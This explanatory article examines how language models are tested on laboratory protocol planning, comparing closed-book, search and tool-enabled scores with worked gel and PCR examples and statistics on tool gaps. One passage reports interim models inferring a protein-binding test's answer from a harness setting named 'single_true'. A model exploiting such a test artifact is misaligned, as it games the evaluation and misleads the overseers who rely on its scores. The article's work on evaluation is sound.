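# Testing AI models on laboratory protocol planning with and without search and tools

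## Protocol planning tests and the kinds of help a model may be given

A laboratory protocol lists the steps of an experiment in order, with the materials, quantities, temperatures and times that each step needs. Protocol planning covers writing a protocol, ordering its steps, correcting it and adapting it. Since about 2023, researchers have tested large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on these tasks. The score depends on both the model and what the testers let it use, which may be only what it learned in training, or also a document in the question, a search engine, a database or a calculator.

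Protocols are mostly short. *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023), an early attempt to grade model-written protocols automatically, collected 100 protocols from the public site protocols.io. On average, they had 12.5 steps and filled about a page. A typical simple case is the agarose gel, which biologists use to sort pieces of DNA by length. The scientist heats agarose powder in a salt buffer until it dissolves, pours the liquid into a tray with a comb in it, lets it set, pulls out the comb, covers the gel with more of the same buffer, loads the DNA into the wells the comb left, and switches on the current.

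### Why developers test models on protocols

Some testers mainly want to know whether a model is useful to scientists. For *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared published protocols with the versions that scientists had modified on Benchling, a software platform for laboratory work, and turned the differences into 149 tasks.

Developers of the most capable models also run protocol tests to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology or chemistry. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, defines capability levels called High and Critical and requires extra safeguards for models at the High level. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry in April 2026, and the evaluations it reported included tests of protocol troubleshooting. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, and the US government's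 Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the model's biological capabilities before release.

Testers choose protocols over plain facts because facts are in textbooks, while much of what makes an experiment work is tacit knowledge, which people learn at the bench and seldom write down. OpenAI describes one of its sets of troubleshooting questions as obscure to anyone without hands-on experience. Most of the published tests use ordinary laboratory work and assume that a model's skill at troubleshooting a failed routine experiment would carry over to a dangerous one. That is plausible, but the data do not establish it. Sivakumar and colleagues say that their benchmark does not measure whether a model improves results at the bench.

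The quantity that matters for risk is uplift, or how much better a person does with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have, such as a search engine, textbooks and colleagues. A model can score well and still give little uplift if the person could have found the same answer without it. An ordinary benchmark tests the model without a human user, so its score is at best indirect evidence of uplift.

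### The main task formats

In the most common format, the model must find an error that the tester has introduced into a working protocol. For example, the altered protocol might tell the scientist to fill the gel tank with distilled water instead of buffer. The tester may then describe the result (after an hour the DNA has barely moved) and ask what to change. The answer is to replace the water with buffer, because distilled water carries too little current. The errors introduced in *LabCompiler* (2026) include swapping a reagent or setting for an incompatible one, deleting a step that a later step depends on, and making two distant steps contradict each other.

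Questions of this format differ in how much they reveal about where an error might be. In one *BioPRM* (2026) task, the model judges whether a specified step is correct. In another, it judges whether there is a substantive error anywhere in the protocol, so it has to search all the steps.

In ordering tasks, the tester shuffles the steps of a protocol and the model has to put them back in order. In the gel example, a model that loads the DNA before covering the gel with buffer has made a real mistake, because the buffer would wash the samples out of the wells. Step ordering is one of five tasks in *BioProBench* (2025), which draws on nearly 27,000 protocols; the others are question answering, error correction, protocol generation and protocol reasoning. O'Donoghue and colleagues use an edit distance to score the order of steps in a generated plan. They count the insertions, deletions and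 substitutions needed to turn the model's sequence into the correct one, then divide by the number of steps in the correct one, so a perfect sequence scores 0. If the correct order is A, B, C, D, E and the model answers A, C, B, D, E, two substitutions fix it and the score is 2/5, or 0.4.

Filling in quantities is the format closest to school arithmetic. For example, an 80 ml gel at 1.5% agarose needs 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 grams of agarose, because the percentage means grams per 100 ml. If the buffer comes as a stock at fifty times working strength, the scientist takes 80/50 = 1.6 ml of stock and adds water up to 80 ml. Calculation is the main point of only 6 of the 149 BenchBench-Protocol tasks, but the other formats also involve numbers, which models handle less well. The ten models in the later version of *BioProBench* did well on general comprehension and much worse on tasks requiring quantitative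 precision or deep reasoning.

Last, the model may have to write a full plan. It gets a goal, such as checking whether a reaction has produced a DNA fragment of about 500 base pairs, and returns the whole procedure. This format is the closest to what a scientist would ask for and the hardest to grade. O'Donoghue and colleagues explain that grading is hard because a tiny change of wording can ruin an experiment yet barely affect the usual measures of text similarity, and because a correct protocol can describe the same technique in one line or in several paragraphs.

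They got round this by having GPT-4 translate each protocol into a kind of computer code, using a small set of named actions for that protocol. The model under test then received the title, a description and the list of actions, and had to produce the code. Graders of more recent tests mostly use rubrics, which are lists of points that a good answer must cover. *K-Bench* (2026), a test built from real requests to a scientific AI agent, describes this as trading a clean answer key for fidelity to real work. One drawback is that scores can depend on the grader. In BenchBench-Protocol, another language model applies the rubric. When Sivakumar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 regrade 20 tasks in place of GPT-5.6 Terra, the average score rose by 5.7 percentage points with no change in the answers, so a difference of that size between two studies with different graders means little.

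### ProtocolQA and its successors

Several current tests derive from ProtocolQA, the protocol category of *LAB-Bench*. FutureHouse, a San Francisco organisation that aims to automate scientific research, released *LAB-Bench* in July 2024. It had 2,457 questions in eight categories, including literature search, databases, figures and DNA sequences. All the questions were multiple-choice, because FutureHouse did not trust models to grade open-ended answers in most of the categories.

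Inspect Evals, an open library of AI tests, includes the public version of *LAB-Bench*, which has 108 ProtocolQA questions. The model may choose "Insufficient information" instead of an answer, so there are three scores. Accuracy is the share of all questions the model answers correctly. Coverage is the share of questions it answers rather than choosing that option, and precision is the share of its answers that are correct. A model that answers 81 of the 108 questions and gets 54 right has an accuracy of 50%, a coverage of 75% and a precision of 67%.

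Most models in 2024 scored well below people on ProtocolQA, but the people could use any tools except AI chatbots, while the models had none. FutureHouse said that ProtocolQA does not require tools. That may be right, but a biologist with a search engine still has an advantage over a model without one.

Multiple-choice questions also let a model rule out unlikely options and guess among the rest, a flaw FutureHouse acknowledged. Developers therefore made open-ended versions. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions so that the model reads the faulty protocol and the failed result, then explains in its own words how to fix the procedure. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience set a consensus baseline of 54%. In April 2026, every model in OpenAI's comparison, including GPT-5.5, still scored below it. ProtocolQA2, a newer test in *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and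 colleagues, 2026), is also open-ended and uses longer protocols.

These questions start from protocols that are mostly public, so a model may have seen the correct version in training. OpenAI built another test, TroubleshootingBench, to avoid this problem. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, with substantial changes to several steps of any that came from a publication, and each protocol has three questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 48.44% for Astra, against 36.4% for a scientist at the 80th percentile of a group of twelve. OpenAI thinks the test may not be useful for much longer. The two tests used different models, different experts and different ways of setting the expert baseline, so their results don't show that models are worse than experts on published protocols and better on private ones.

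### The ladder of test settings

The settings below run roughly from less help to more. Each one takes some work off the model and leaves the rest to it.

| Setting | What the model gets | What it still has to do itself |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question alone | Recall the method and its numbers from training, and do the arithmetic unaided |
| Document-supplied | The question and the text that the task needs | Read the text closely, see which part matters, and add the background that the text leaves out |
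| Search in a fixed collection | A search tool over documents that the testers have chosen | Word a query, pick the right document, and apply it to the case |
| Live web search | A search engine and the open web | All of that, and also judge which pages to trust and whether they describe the same version of the method |
| Database access | Queries to structured records, such as DNA sequences | Know which database to ask, use the right identifier, and extract the exact entry |
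| Calculation and code | A calculator or a programming environment | Decide what to compute, set it up with the right units, and notice an absurd result |
| Full agent harness | Several of these tools, with files, memory and many steps | Plan the work, choose a tool at each point, keep track of results, and decide when to stop |

Suppose a scientist wants to adapt the gel protocol to very short pieces of DNA, using a particular brand of agarose. In the closed-book setting, the model must recall that short pieces need a denser gel, and roughly how dense. If the testers paste in the manufacturer's instruction sheet, the right percentage is probably in a table, and the model only has to find the correct row. With a search tool, the model must first find the sheet, and it may retrieve the one for another product. A calculator doesn't help the model find the percentage, but it prevents arithmetic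 errors in converting the percentage to grams.

Searching a fixed collection of documents is quite different from searching the live web. *BioProBench* comes with ProAgent, a system that looks up passages in the benchmark's own collection of protocols before it answers. Testers know what is in such a collection and can repeat the test later on the same documents. The web changes from day to day, and each search engine shows a different part of it. In BenchBench-Protocol, Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models used their own providers' search tools, while the open models used a commercial service called Exa. Claude Opus 5 came first with 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Some of that spread may come from the different search tools, which Sivakumar and colleagues list as a limitation.

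A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, files and memory and limits how many steps it can take. The model only produces text. When that text contains a request to search or to run a program, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads next. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches the step limit. In one of OpenAI's protein-engineering tests, for instance, Astra had an isolated computer with Python and web search.

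Details of a harness can unintentionally affect a score. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind a target and was not told that only one ever did. Some interim versions of its models inferred this from the name of a setting in the harness, which included the phrase "single_true".

Testers can also skip levels of help. A model may have code but no web access, or web access but no code, so "tool-enabled" is vague unless the tester names the tools. The tool gap is a model's score with tools minus its score without them on the same tasks. If the score rises from 40% to 55%, the gap is 15 points, but to interpret it a reader has to know which tools the testers added and what the model already had.

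### Why "no tools" is ambiguous

FutureHouse ran every part of LAB-Bench without tools, but the tests fell into two settings. Questions in the literature category are closed-book, because they depend on a research paper that the model does not see. Each ProtocolQA question contains the protocol, with every step and quantity, so that test is document-supplied.

However, the model reads a version of the protocol that contains an error. A manufacturer's sheet contains the answer to a question about gel density, but a protocol that wrongly says to fill the tank with water does not supply the correct word, "buffer", at that step. To correct it, the model has to recall that DNA moves in an electric field and that pure water conducts electricity poorly. A no-tools score on ProtocolQA therefore measures both reading and background knowledge. It does not show whether the model could have written the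 protocol from scratch.

The way a question is presented can help a model as much as a tool can. O'Donoghue and colleagues asked models to choose the next action in a half-finished protocol from a list. When the list kept the order in which GPT-4 had first written the actions, which tends to follow the protocol, GPT-4 chose correctly 70.6% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the list, its accuracy fell to 57.0%, and that of the older GPT-3.5 fell from 65% to 36.1%. Neither model had search or a calculator in either condition. Answer options and a pointer to the suspect step also give this kind of help. *LabCompiler* therefore withholds the options, so the system has to find the defect, repair it and leave the sound parts of the protocol unchanged.

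Knowledge removal keeps chosen knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data, or suppresses that knowledge after training. The aim is a model that cannot help with a hazardous task even if a user gets past its refusals. Because removal acts on the knowledge stored in the model, a closed-book test can show its effect directly, while a test that supplies the missing text may show much less of it.

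## How search, databases and calculation change a protocol answer

A protocol answer combines several kinds of work, and a tool that helps with one may not help with another. Suppose a scientist asks a model to plan a PCR (polymerase chain reaction), which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough of it to see on a gel. The table lists the parts of the answer and the help that can correct a mistake in each.

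| Part of the answer | In the PCR request | What can repair a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled facts | The temperature rule for this enzyme | Search, or a database if the fact is an exact record such as a DNA sequence |
| Finding a source | The manual for this enzyme rather than a similar product | A better search tool or a better query |
| Reading it correctly | The row of the manual's table that applies here | No tool directly, though fewer irrelevant pages help |
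| Adapting it | Turning a recipe for another volume and machine into one for this laboratory | Search, if someone has published the same adaptation; a calculator, for the scaling only |
| Arithmetic | The volume of each liquid | A calculator or code |
| Practical judgement | Suspecting that a sample is impure | No tool; it takes experience or a result from the bench |

With a search tool, a model depends less on memory, but it can open the wrong page or misread the right one. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) measured these two failures separately in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*. Eighteen medical experts checked the answers that GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave to 200 medical questions, with and without 16 retrieved passages per question. Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and all 16 together covered a third of the statements that a correct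 answer needed. GPT-4o cited only about half of the relevant passages, and more than half of the passages it cited were irrelevant. Both models gave slightly less factual and less complete answers with the passages than without them. These models are old, and newer ones search for themselves, but newer models still have to find the right pages and read them correctly.

Databases matter most for facts that have to be exact. A model may describe a gene's function correctly and still get a letter of its sequence wrong, and one wrong letter at the end of a primer (a short piece of DNA that marks where copying starts) can make a PCR fail. If the model looks up the right gene in the right organism, a sequence database returns the exact letters, which the model can also use to calculate the expected length of the copied fragment.

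The success rates for different parts of an answer also multiply. Suppose an answer is right only if its facts, arithmetic and practical judgement are all right, and a model gets the facts right 70% of the time, the arithmetic 80% and the judgement 90%, independently. It then gets about 50% of its answers right (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). A perfect calculator alone raises this to 63%, and a search tool that lifts the facts to 90% raises it to 65%. Together they raise it to 81%, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. With perfect facts and arithmetic, the score would still be only 90%, because the judgement would be wrong one time in ten.

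### A PCR mix for 24 reactions

The scientist wants 24 reactions of 25 microlitres (µl) each. Every tube needs an enzyme that copies DNA, two primers, water and a DNA sample. The enzyme comes in a mix at twice its working strength (a 2x mix), so the mix fills half of the final volume. The primers come at 10 micromolar (µM) and must end up at 0.5 µM. That is a twentyfold dilution, so each primer takes 25/20 = 1.25 µl. If the sample takes 1 µl, the remaining 9 µl is water.

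To save work, the scientist mixes everything except the samples in one tube and then shares it out. Some liquid always sticks to the pipette tips, so she makes 10% extra, enough for 24 × 1.1 = 26.4 reactions.

| Ingredient | One reaction (µl) | Shared mix, with 10% spare (µl) |
|---|---|---|
| 2x enzyme mix | 12.5 | 330 |
| Primer 1, at 10 µM | 1.25 | 33 |
| Primer 2, at 10 µM | 1.25 | 33 |
| Water | 9 | 237.6 |
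| Total of the shared mix | 24 | 633.6 |
| DNA sample | 1 | The scientist adds it to each tube separately |

The model also has to give the annealing temperature, at which the primers bind to the DNA. A common rule for Taq, the ordinary PCR enzyme, is to go about 5 degrees below the primers' melting temperature, at which they come off the DNA, so primers that melt at 60 °C would anneal at 55 °C. If the scientist is using a high-fidelity enzyme, which makes fewer copying errors, its manual may recommend 3 degrees above the melting temperature, or 63 °C. At 55 °C the primers may then bind in the wrong places, and the gel may show extra bands. The scientist can't spot the mistake from the volumes, because both kinds of enzyme come as 2x mixes. A model with search can correct it if it opens the manual for the right product.

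Suppose the model has the right temperature but multiplies 1.25 by 26.4 and writes 23 µl instead of 33. The primer ends up at about 0.35 µM, and the band may be weak. A calculator prevents this error, but the model can still set up the calculation incorrectly. If it assumes that the primers only need to be at 0.5 µM in the half of the tube that is not enzyme mix, the calculator will correctly return 0.625 µl per reaction, half of what the scientist needs.

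Finally, suppose that every number is right but one sample still contains alcohol from the DNA extraction. The alcohol can stop the enzyme, and then that tube gives no band. A calculator can't help with this. Search can turn up possible causes and advice to run a control with DNA that has worked before, but it can't show which cause applies to this tube. The scientist has to clean or dilute the sample and try again.

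*A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested ProtoPilot, an agent that writes protocols and turns them into instructions for laboratory robots. In one experiment, the researchers put DNA into bacteria and spread the cells on plates with ampicillin, an antibiotic that should have killed every cell without the new DNA. Colonies grew even on the control plate, and the other plates were too crowded for anyone to pick a single colony. ProtoPilot attributed this to inactive ampicillin and too much liquid on the plates. With fresh plates and less liquid, the control stayed empty and the other plates had separate colonies. The rerun changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much each mattered, though growth on the control points to the antibiotic. The system could not have learned from any document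 beforehand that this batch of ampicillin was inactive.

### When search raises a score

A simple formula shows when a search tool is worth having. Let r be the chance that the model finds the right source, a its accuracy when it does, and b its accuracy when it does not. Its score with search is then

s = r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model scores 0.5 closed-book. With search, it finds the right source with probability r, and its average score is a when it does and b when it doesn't, so its expected score is s = ra + (1 − r)b. If r is 0.7, a is 0.8 and b is 0.4, then s = 0.56 + 0.12 = 0.68, a gain of 0.18. If r is 0.4 and b is 0.3, with a still at 0.8, then s = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.50, and search adds nothing. In general, when a is greater than b, search helps if r is greater than (c − b)/(a − b), where c is the closed-book score. In this example, the model has to find the right source more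 than 40% of the time if b is 0.3, or more than 25% of the time if b is 0.4.

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) reports figures that fit this formula. On a set of general questions, Llama-3.1-8B was right 56.7% of the time when its prompt included a relevant passage and 12.8% when it did not. Its overall score was 40.3%, which implies an r of about 0.63. The researchers chose some of the passages themselves, so this r does not measure search engine quality. They then trained the model further on prompts full of misleading passages. Accuracy with a relevant passage rose by 3 points, to 59.8%, while accuracy without one (b) rose to 32.0%, and the overall score reached 49.4%. About 7 of the 9 points gained came from the increase in b, with no improvement in the search.

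To show that search did harm, a tester has to compare the two settings on the same questions. A value of b below the closed-book score is not enough, because the questions on which search fails are often obscure, and the model might have done badly on them from memory too. In the example with no gain, suppose the model would have got 30% of those questions right from memory. For its closed-book score to be 0.5, it must then have been able to answer 80% of the questions whose sources it did find. Search would have added nothing because it found answers the model could already give.

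### Why a failed search can be worse than none

A failed search can lower a model's accuracy when its instructions forbid it to ignore useless pages and answer from memory. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in a system that retrieves passages and tells the model to answer only from them. The model was right 83.7% of the time without passages, when it was allowed to use its memory, and 77.6% of the time with properly retrieved passages. With three true passages on other subjects, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, so b was zero. The test had only 37 distinct questions, and the runs without passages needed a different instruction, so the 6-point difference is weak evidence. The refusals are much clearer evidence, and they came from the instruction rather than from a lack of knowledge.

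More often, the model finds a plausible but wrong page and answers from it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used 144 questions about facts that change, such as records and rankings. GPT-5.4 got 48.6% right without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. It did worse than without search when it used Tavily, a commercial search service (41.0%), or another outside tool (36.1%). The drop with Tavily is 11 questions, and some of that may be chance, but the drop of 18 questions with the other tool is harder to dismiss.

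Hu and colleagues also examined why the two best systems, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with their own search tools, still failed. They gave each model only the correct pages and asked the question again. If the answer was still wrong, the model had misread the pages. If the answer was right but became wrong when the other pages were put back in the prompt, those pages had distracted the model. Distraction was the main problem, ahead of failure to find the right page.

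Hu and colleagues also used fixed sets of documents to test how misleading pages affect accuracy. GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of the questions correctly when it had only the correct pages. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%, and adding a mixture of outdated pages and pages on a closely related subject reduced it to 55.6%. When the researchers also added invented pages and pages with falsified dates, and hid the web addresses, the score fell to 34.0%. The model had scored 35.4% on the same questions closed-book, so having the correct pages among these others did not improve its score.

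Some of the misleading pages have close counterparts in laboratory work, although these questions were not about it. One type of page matched the subject of the question but missed one of its conditions, for instance by giving a national record instead of a world record. A manual for the wrong PCR enzyme has the same flaw. It is accurate and comes from a trustworthy source, so a model that checks only the publisher and date will accept it. Hu and colleagues found that models rely on such signals. Accuracy fell by 23.6 points when the researchers swapped the web addresses of correct and false pages without changing the text.

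Better search engines do not necessarily solve this. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages near the top of the results were the most misleading, and that a second ranking step, meant to improve the results, made the top ones even more misleading. Passages that the search engine wrongly ranks highly also tend to mislead the model. A better tool may therefore raise r and lower b. Even when the correct passage was also present, a highly misleading one lowered the scores of the seven models tested by 6 to 11 points. All seven were small or medium-sized open models from 2024.

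People seem to handle bad pages better than models do. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), models and people searched a collection of articles about invented events, so neither could rely on memory. Putting one false article at the top of the results cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though true articles were still available and there was no limit on its searches. The accuracy of people using the same search tool fell from 98% to 93%. This is closer to a worst case than a typical one, because GPT-5 is more than a year old and few ordinary searches put a deliberate falsehood first.

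Filtering search results can prevent some of this damage, though a filter can also remove a page that the model needs. Kim and colleagues removed irrelevant passages before the model read them and rewrote the queries, which improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on one set of medical exam questions by 12%. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a similar filter raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 43.1% to 57.6% with false pages that had visible web addresses. With only outdated and off-target pages, the filter lowered the score slightly, from 55.6% to 52.8%.

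### The tool gap and the share of headroom

In symbols, the tool gap is s_tools − s_closed, where s_closed is the score without the tools. An alternative measure divides the gap by the headroom, the part of the test that the model was getting wrong:

(s_tools − s_closed)/(1 − s_closed)

A rise from 0.50 to 0.68 is a gap of 18 points, or 36% of the headroom (0.18/0.50), which is the distance from the starting score to a perfect one. The two measures can rank models differently. In the main comparison by Hu and colleagues, search raised the open model Qwen3.8-27B from 16.7% to 40.3%, a gap of 23.6 points, and GPT-5.4 from 48.6% to 70.1%, a gap of 21.5. Qwen gained more points, but GPT-5.4 closed more of its headroom, 42% compared with Qwen's 28%.

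Comparing how much models gain from tools is misleading when their starting scores are far apart, because a model that already scores 95% can't gain more than 5 points. A small gain can also have several causes. In *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of knowledge across many academic disciplines, web search added 1.5 to 5.17 points to the scores of five leading models. The models may have known most of the answers already, or the questions may have needed reasoning that no web page supplies.

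The share of headroom closed can mislead near the top of the scale. On a 100-question test, a rise from 96 to 98 correct answers closes half the headroom but is only two questions. Errors in the answer key also distort this measure. If 10% of the key is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores about 90%, so a rise from 80% to 88% closes 40% of the apparent headroom but 80% of the headroom actually available. Losses look especially odd because a 10-point fall counts as −100% from a score of 90% but only −20% from a score of 50%.

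Both measures are also net figures. A tool that repairs 20 answers out of 100 and spoils 10 others produces the same 10-point gap as a tool that repairs 10 and spoils none. In *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer requests for information, turning on search made no meaningful difference to the factual accuracy of three leading models. Search may have changed few answers, or it may have spoiled about as many as it repaired. Testers can show which happened by publishing how many answers were repaired and how many were spoiled.

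Last, the score with tools may differ from the score without them for reasons unrelated to the tools. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) compares five commercial models with and without their vendors' search tools. For three of them, the harness also worked differently in the two conditions. The instructions in the search condition told every model to search only for current information or obscure facts it did not know. A model that is wrongly confident about a fact won't look it up under that instruction, so a different instruction might have produced a different gap between the two scores.

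### How one protocol-writing agent works

Jiang and colleagues built ProtoPilot, a system that combines retrieval, drafting, checking and revision. A coordinating agent first retrieves background knowledge, published protocols and records of its earlier tasks from a stored collection. It uses these to divide the goal into modules, such as preparing a piece of DNA or checking the product. It can also ask the user which materials and instruments the laboratory has.

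A second agent, which uses a model trained to write protocols, drafts one module at a time. It receives the module's goal, the text the coordinator has accepted so far and what later modules will need. It returns steps with quantities. The coordinator checks each draft against a rubric for biological plausibility, completeness, consistent numbers and safety. If a module fails, the coordinator sends it back for another draft.

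When the protocol is complete, a third agent turns it into code for a laboratory robot. Software then checks that the code is valid, that its numbers match the protocol and that it doesn't specify impossible volumes or put two containers in the same place. After the experiment, the coordinator receives the results and has the failed steps rewritten, as with the ampicillin plates. Jiang and colleagues call the system self-evolving because it also writes, tests and improves its own library of routines for producing robot code.

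ProtoPilot can do routine work. It planned a PCR screen of 24 bacterial colonies, much like the example above, and all 24 gave a fragment of the expected length. Across 294 protocol-writing tasks, it scored 94.7 on a rubric, 3.2 points above the next-best system and more than 6 above every general-purpose model. The rubric is similar to the one ProtoPilot uses to check its own drafts, which may have raised its score. In a better test, three laboratory scientists ranked protocols from seven systems without knowing which system had written them. On average, they put ProtoPilot first for 70.6% of 34 requests, although one scientist did so for only 38.2%.

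Jiang and colleagues published no ablations (runs of the same system with one component removed), so we cannot tell how much of ProtoPilot's lead comes from retrieval, the specially trained model or the checks. On ProtocolQA2, ProtoPilot scored 63.2% and Gemini 3 Pro with ordinary tools scored 62.0%, so the additional components may matter little for troubleshooting questions.

BioProAgent, which came second on the rubric, also drafts, checks and corrects. It checks for missing controls and implausible quantities. Liu, Lv and colleagues report in *Towards Reliable Autonomous Wet-Lab Experimentation* that it scored 81.55% on the error-correction task of *BioProBench*, against 64.83% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the plain models. Again, comparing a whole system with plain models can't show which component made the difference.

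*BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the cause because it kept the underlying model the same in each comparison. Its agent searches the literature and protocols.io, picks one main source, sorts its content into operations, materials, recipes, timing and troubleshooting, and plans the steps before writing them out. Fixed rules, rather than a model, then check the draft for missing steps and inconsistent numbers. The study compared the agent with FlashRAG, a simpler retrieval system, on 47 tasks with four different models. The agent scored between 11.9 and 16.3 points higher out of 100. In one task on growing retinal cells, it gave the oxygen level for each stage, which FlashRAG left out.

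Both systems retrieved sources, so this gain reflects differences in how the agent chose, read and organised them. Qiu and colleagues did not remove the planning or the checks one at a time, so the contribution of each is still unknown. Their rubric mostly measures fidelity to the source article, so an agent can score well by copying a good protocol accurately, even if it could not adapt that protocol to a laboratory with different equipment.

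## How much literature search raises scores on protocol tasks

*LABBench2* comes closer to isolating the effect of search than comparisons between whole protocol-writing systems do. Laurent and colleagues ran the same models on the same tasks with and without tools, mainly web search and code execution. The benchmark has more than 1,900 tasks, including 125 ProtocolQA2 tasks on troubleshooting a laboratory protocol.

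On those 125 tasks, four of the five models scored 3 to 8 points higher with tools, and the fifth scored 18 points higher. Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance, and search may not be the only cause of the rest.

### How the ProtocolQA2 tasks work

Laurent and colleagues hired biologists to write the tasks. Each writer started from a protocol on protocols.io, a methods section in the structured format of the publisher Cell Press, or their own protocol, sometimes unpublished. The writer then introduced one error, such as a changed incubation temperature, that would make the experiment clearly fail. The model reads a description of the failed result and has to identify which error would explain it. The prompt includes an instruction to name only one error, because models otherwise tend to suggest several changes at once.

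For example, a common way to clean up DNA is to pass it through a small filter column. The DNA sticks to the filter, an alcohol-based wash buffer rinses away the impurities, and water then releases the DNA into a fresh tube. A task writer could replace the water in the last step with wash buffer and tell the model that the final tube contains almost no DNA. The model should answer that wash buffer keeps DNA on the filter, so the last step needs water.

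Some tasks are also more realistic than those in the original ProtocolQA because the error is in the published document itself, such as a PDF.

Researchers, most of them at Edison Scientific, gave the models the protocol as a file both with and without tools, so the comparison measures what tools add when a model already has the document. In the DNA example, a model without tools can already read every step, so search can only add background, such as the manual for the filter column.

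### Scores with and without tools

The leaderboard for Edison Scientific's *ProtocolQA2* gives one full run in each setting for five models. The last two columns follow from the scores.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap (points) | Extra tasks correct, of 125 | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.6% | 61.6% | 8.0 | 10 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.6% | 58.4% | 4.8 | 6 | 10% |
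| GPT-5.2 Pro | 47.2% | 50.4% | 3.2 | 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.0% | 41.6% | 5.6 | 7 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.8% | 51.2% | 18.4 | 23 | 27% |

When they announced the benchmark, Laurent and colleagues described the gains from tools as dramatic but variable, which is fair for the benchmark as a whole. They report a mean score for GPT-5.2 of 34.5% without tools and 60.9% with them, a gain of 26 points, compared with 6 on the protocol tasks. The 26 points are approximate because the runs with tools cover 14 of the benchmark's 15 parts, while GPT-5.2's run without them covers all 15. Some of the gain also comes from code, which helps with the DNA sequence and cloning tasks.

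Search may raise scores on protocol tasks only slightly because the task already supplies the document, and a capable model can often remember the basic knowledge the document leaves out. When several steps look suspicious, the model also has to decide which one explains the result, and search may turn up more possible causes without helping it choose. Search should help most when the error involves a fact about a particular product, such as the working temperature of an unusual enzyme.

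### How much of the gap could be chance

A score on 125 tasks is uncertain because another 125 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different result. If the true success rate is p and there are n tasks, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 4.5 percentage points when p is near 0.5 and n = 125. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores of this kind is about 6.3 points (4.5 × √2), so a 95% interval for the difference extends about 12 points in each direction.

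Gemini's gap of 8 points therefore has an interval from about −4 to 20. The intervals for Opus 4.6 and the two GPT models also include zero. Only Opus 4.5's gap, at three standard errors, is clearly larger than chance would explain. A tester would need about 800 tasks for a 5-point gap to be two standard errors from zero by this method.

This calculation is too cautious, because both runs used the same tasks. What matters in a paired comparison is how many answers the tools repaired (b) and how many they spoiled (c). The standard error of the gap is then

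√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Gemini got 10 more tasks right with tools than without. If the tools corrected 10 answers and spoiled none, the standard error of the gap is 2.4 points and the gap is convincing. If they corrected 20 and spoiled 10, the standard error is 4.3 points and the gap is borderline. If they corrected 35 and spoiled 25, the standard error is 6.2 points, only slightly below the standard error for an unpaired comparison. The leaderboard has only total scores, so a reader cannot tell which case applies.

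All five gaps are positive, and they average 8.0 points, or 5.4 excluding Opus 4.5. If tools made no difference and each gap was equally likely to be positive or negative, all five would be positive 1 time in 32. The models answered the same questions, so their results are not fully independent, but together they make a small positive effect more likely than none.

Opus 4.5's large gap between its scores with and without tools may owe more to an unusually poor run without tools than to any special benefit from search. It scored 7 points below its successor, Opus 4.6, with tools and 21 points below it without them.

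The leaderboard also has rows marked "retry", but in these Opus 4.5 scored lower with tools (31.4%) than without them (48.4%). Edison Scientific does not explain the label, but these cannot be ordinary runs of the full test, because no whole number of correct answers out of 125 gives either score. They also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than the full runs. They are probably repeats of part of the test, perhaps of tasks that had failed for technical reasons. If so, the two rows may cover different tasks, and the difference between their scores would not measure the effect of tools. The retries date from January 2026 and the full Opus 4.5 runs from March, so the retries probably belong to an earlier attempt.

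A repeat run by another group also indicates how noisy the scores are. Generality Labs maintains a version of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark, which is listed in Inspect Evals. In June 2026, GPT-5.2 scored 44.7% on ProtocolQA2 in that version, with a standard error of 4.5 points, compared with 41.6% in the original run with tools. The repeat used a different harness and left out two answers that the grading model refused to mark. The 3-point difference between the two runs is more than half the gap between GPT-5.2's original scores with and without tools.

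### More reasoning as well as more tools

Edison labels the runs with tools "tools,high". According to the notes on the outside repeat, "high" is the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The runs without tools have no such label, so the gap probably combines the effects of tools and more reasoning.

The running times fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 averaged 8 seconds per task without tools and about 78 seconds with them. Searching and running code took some of the extra time, but probably not all of it. A fair comparison would use the same reasoning effort in both settings, or add a third run with high effort and no tools.

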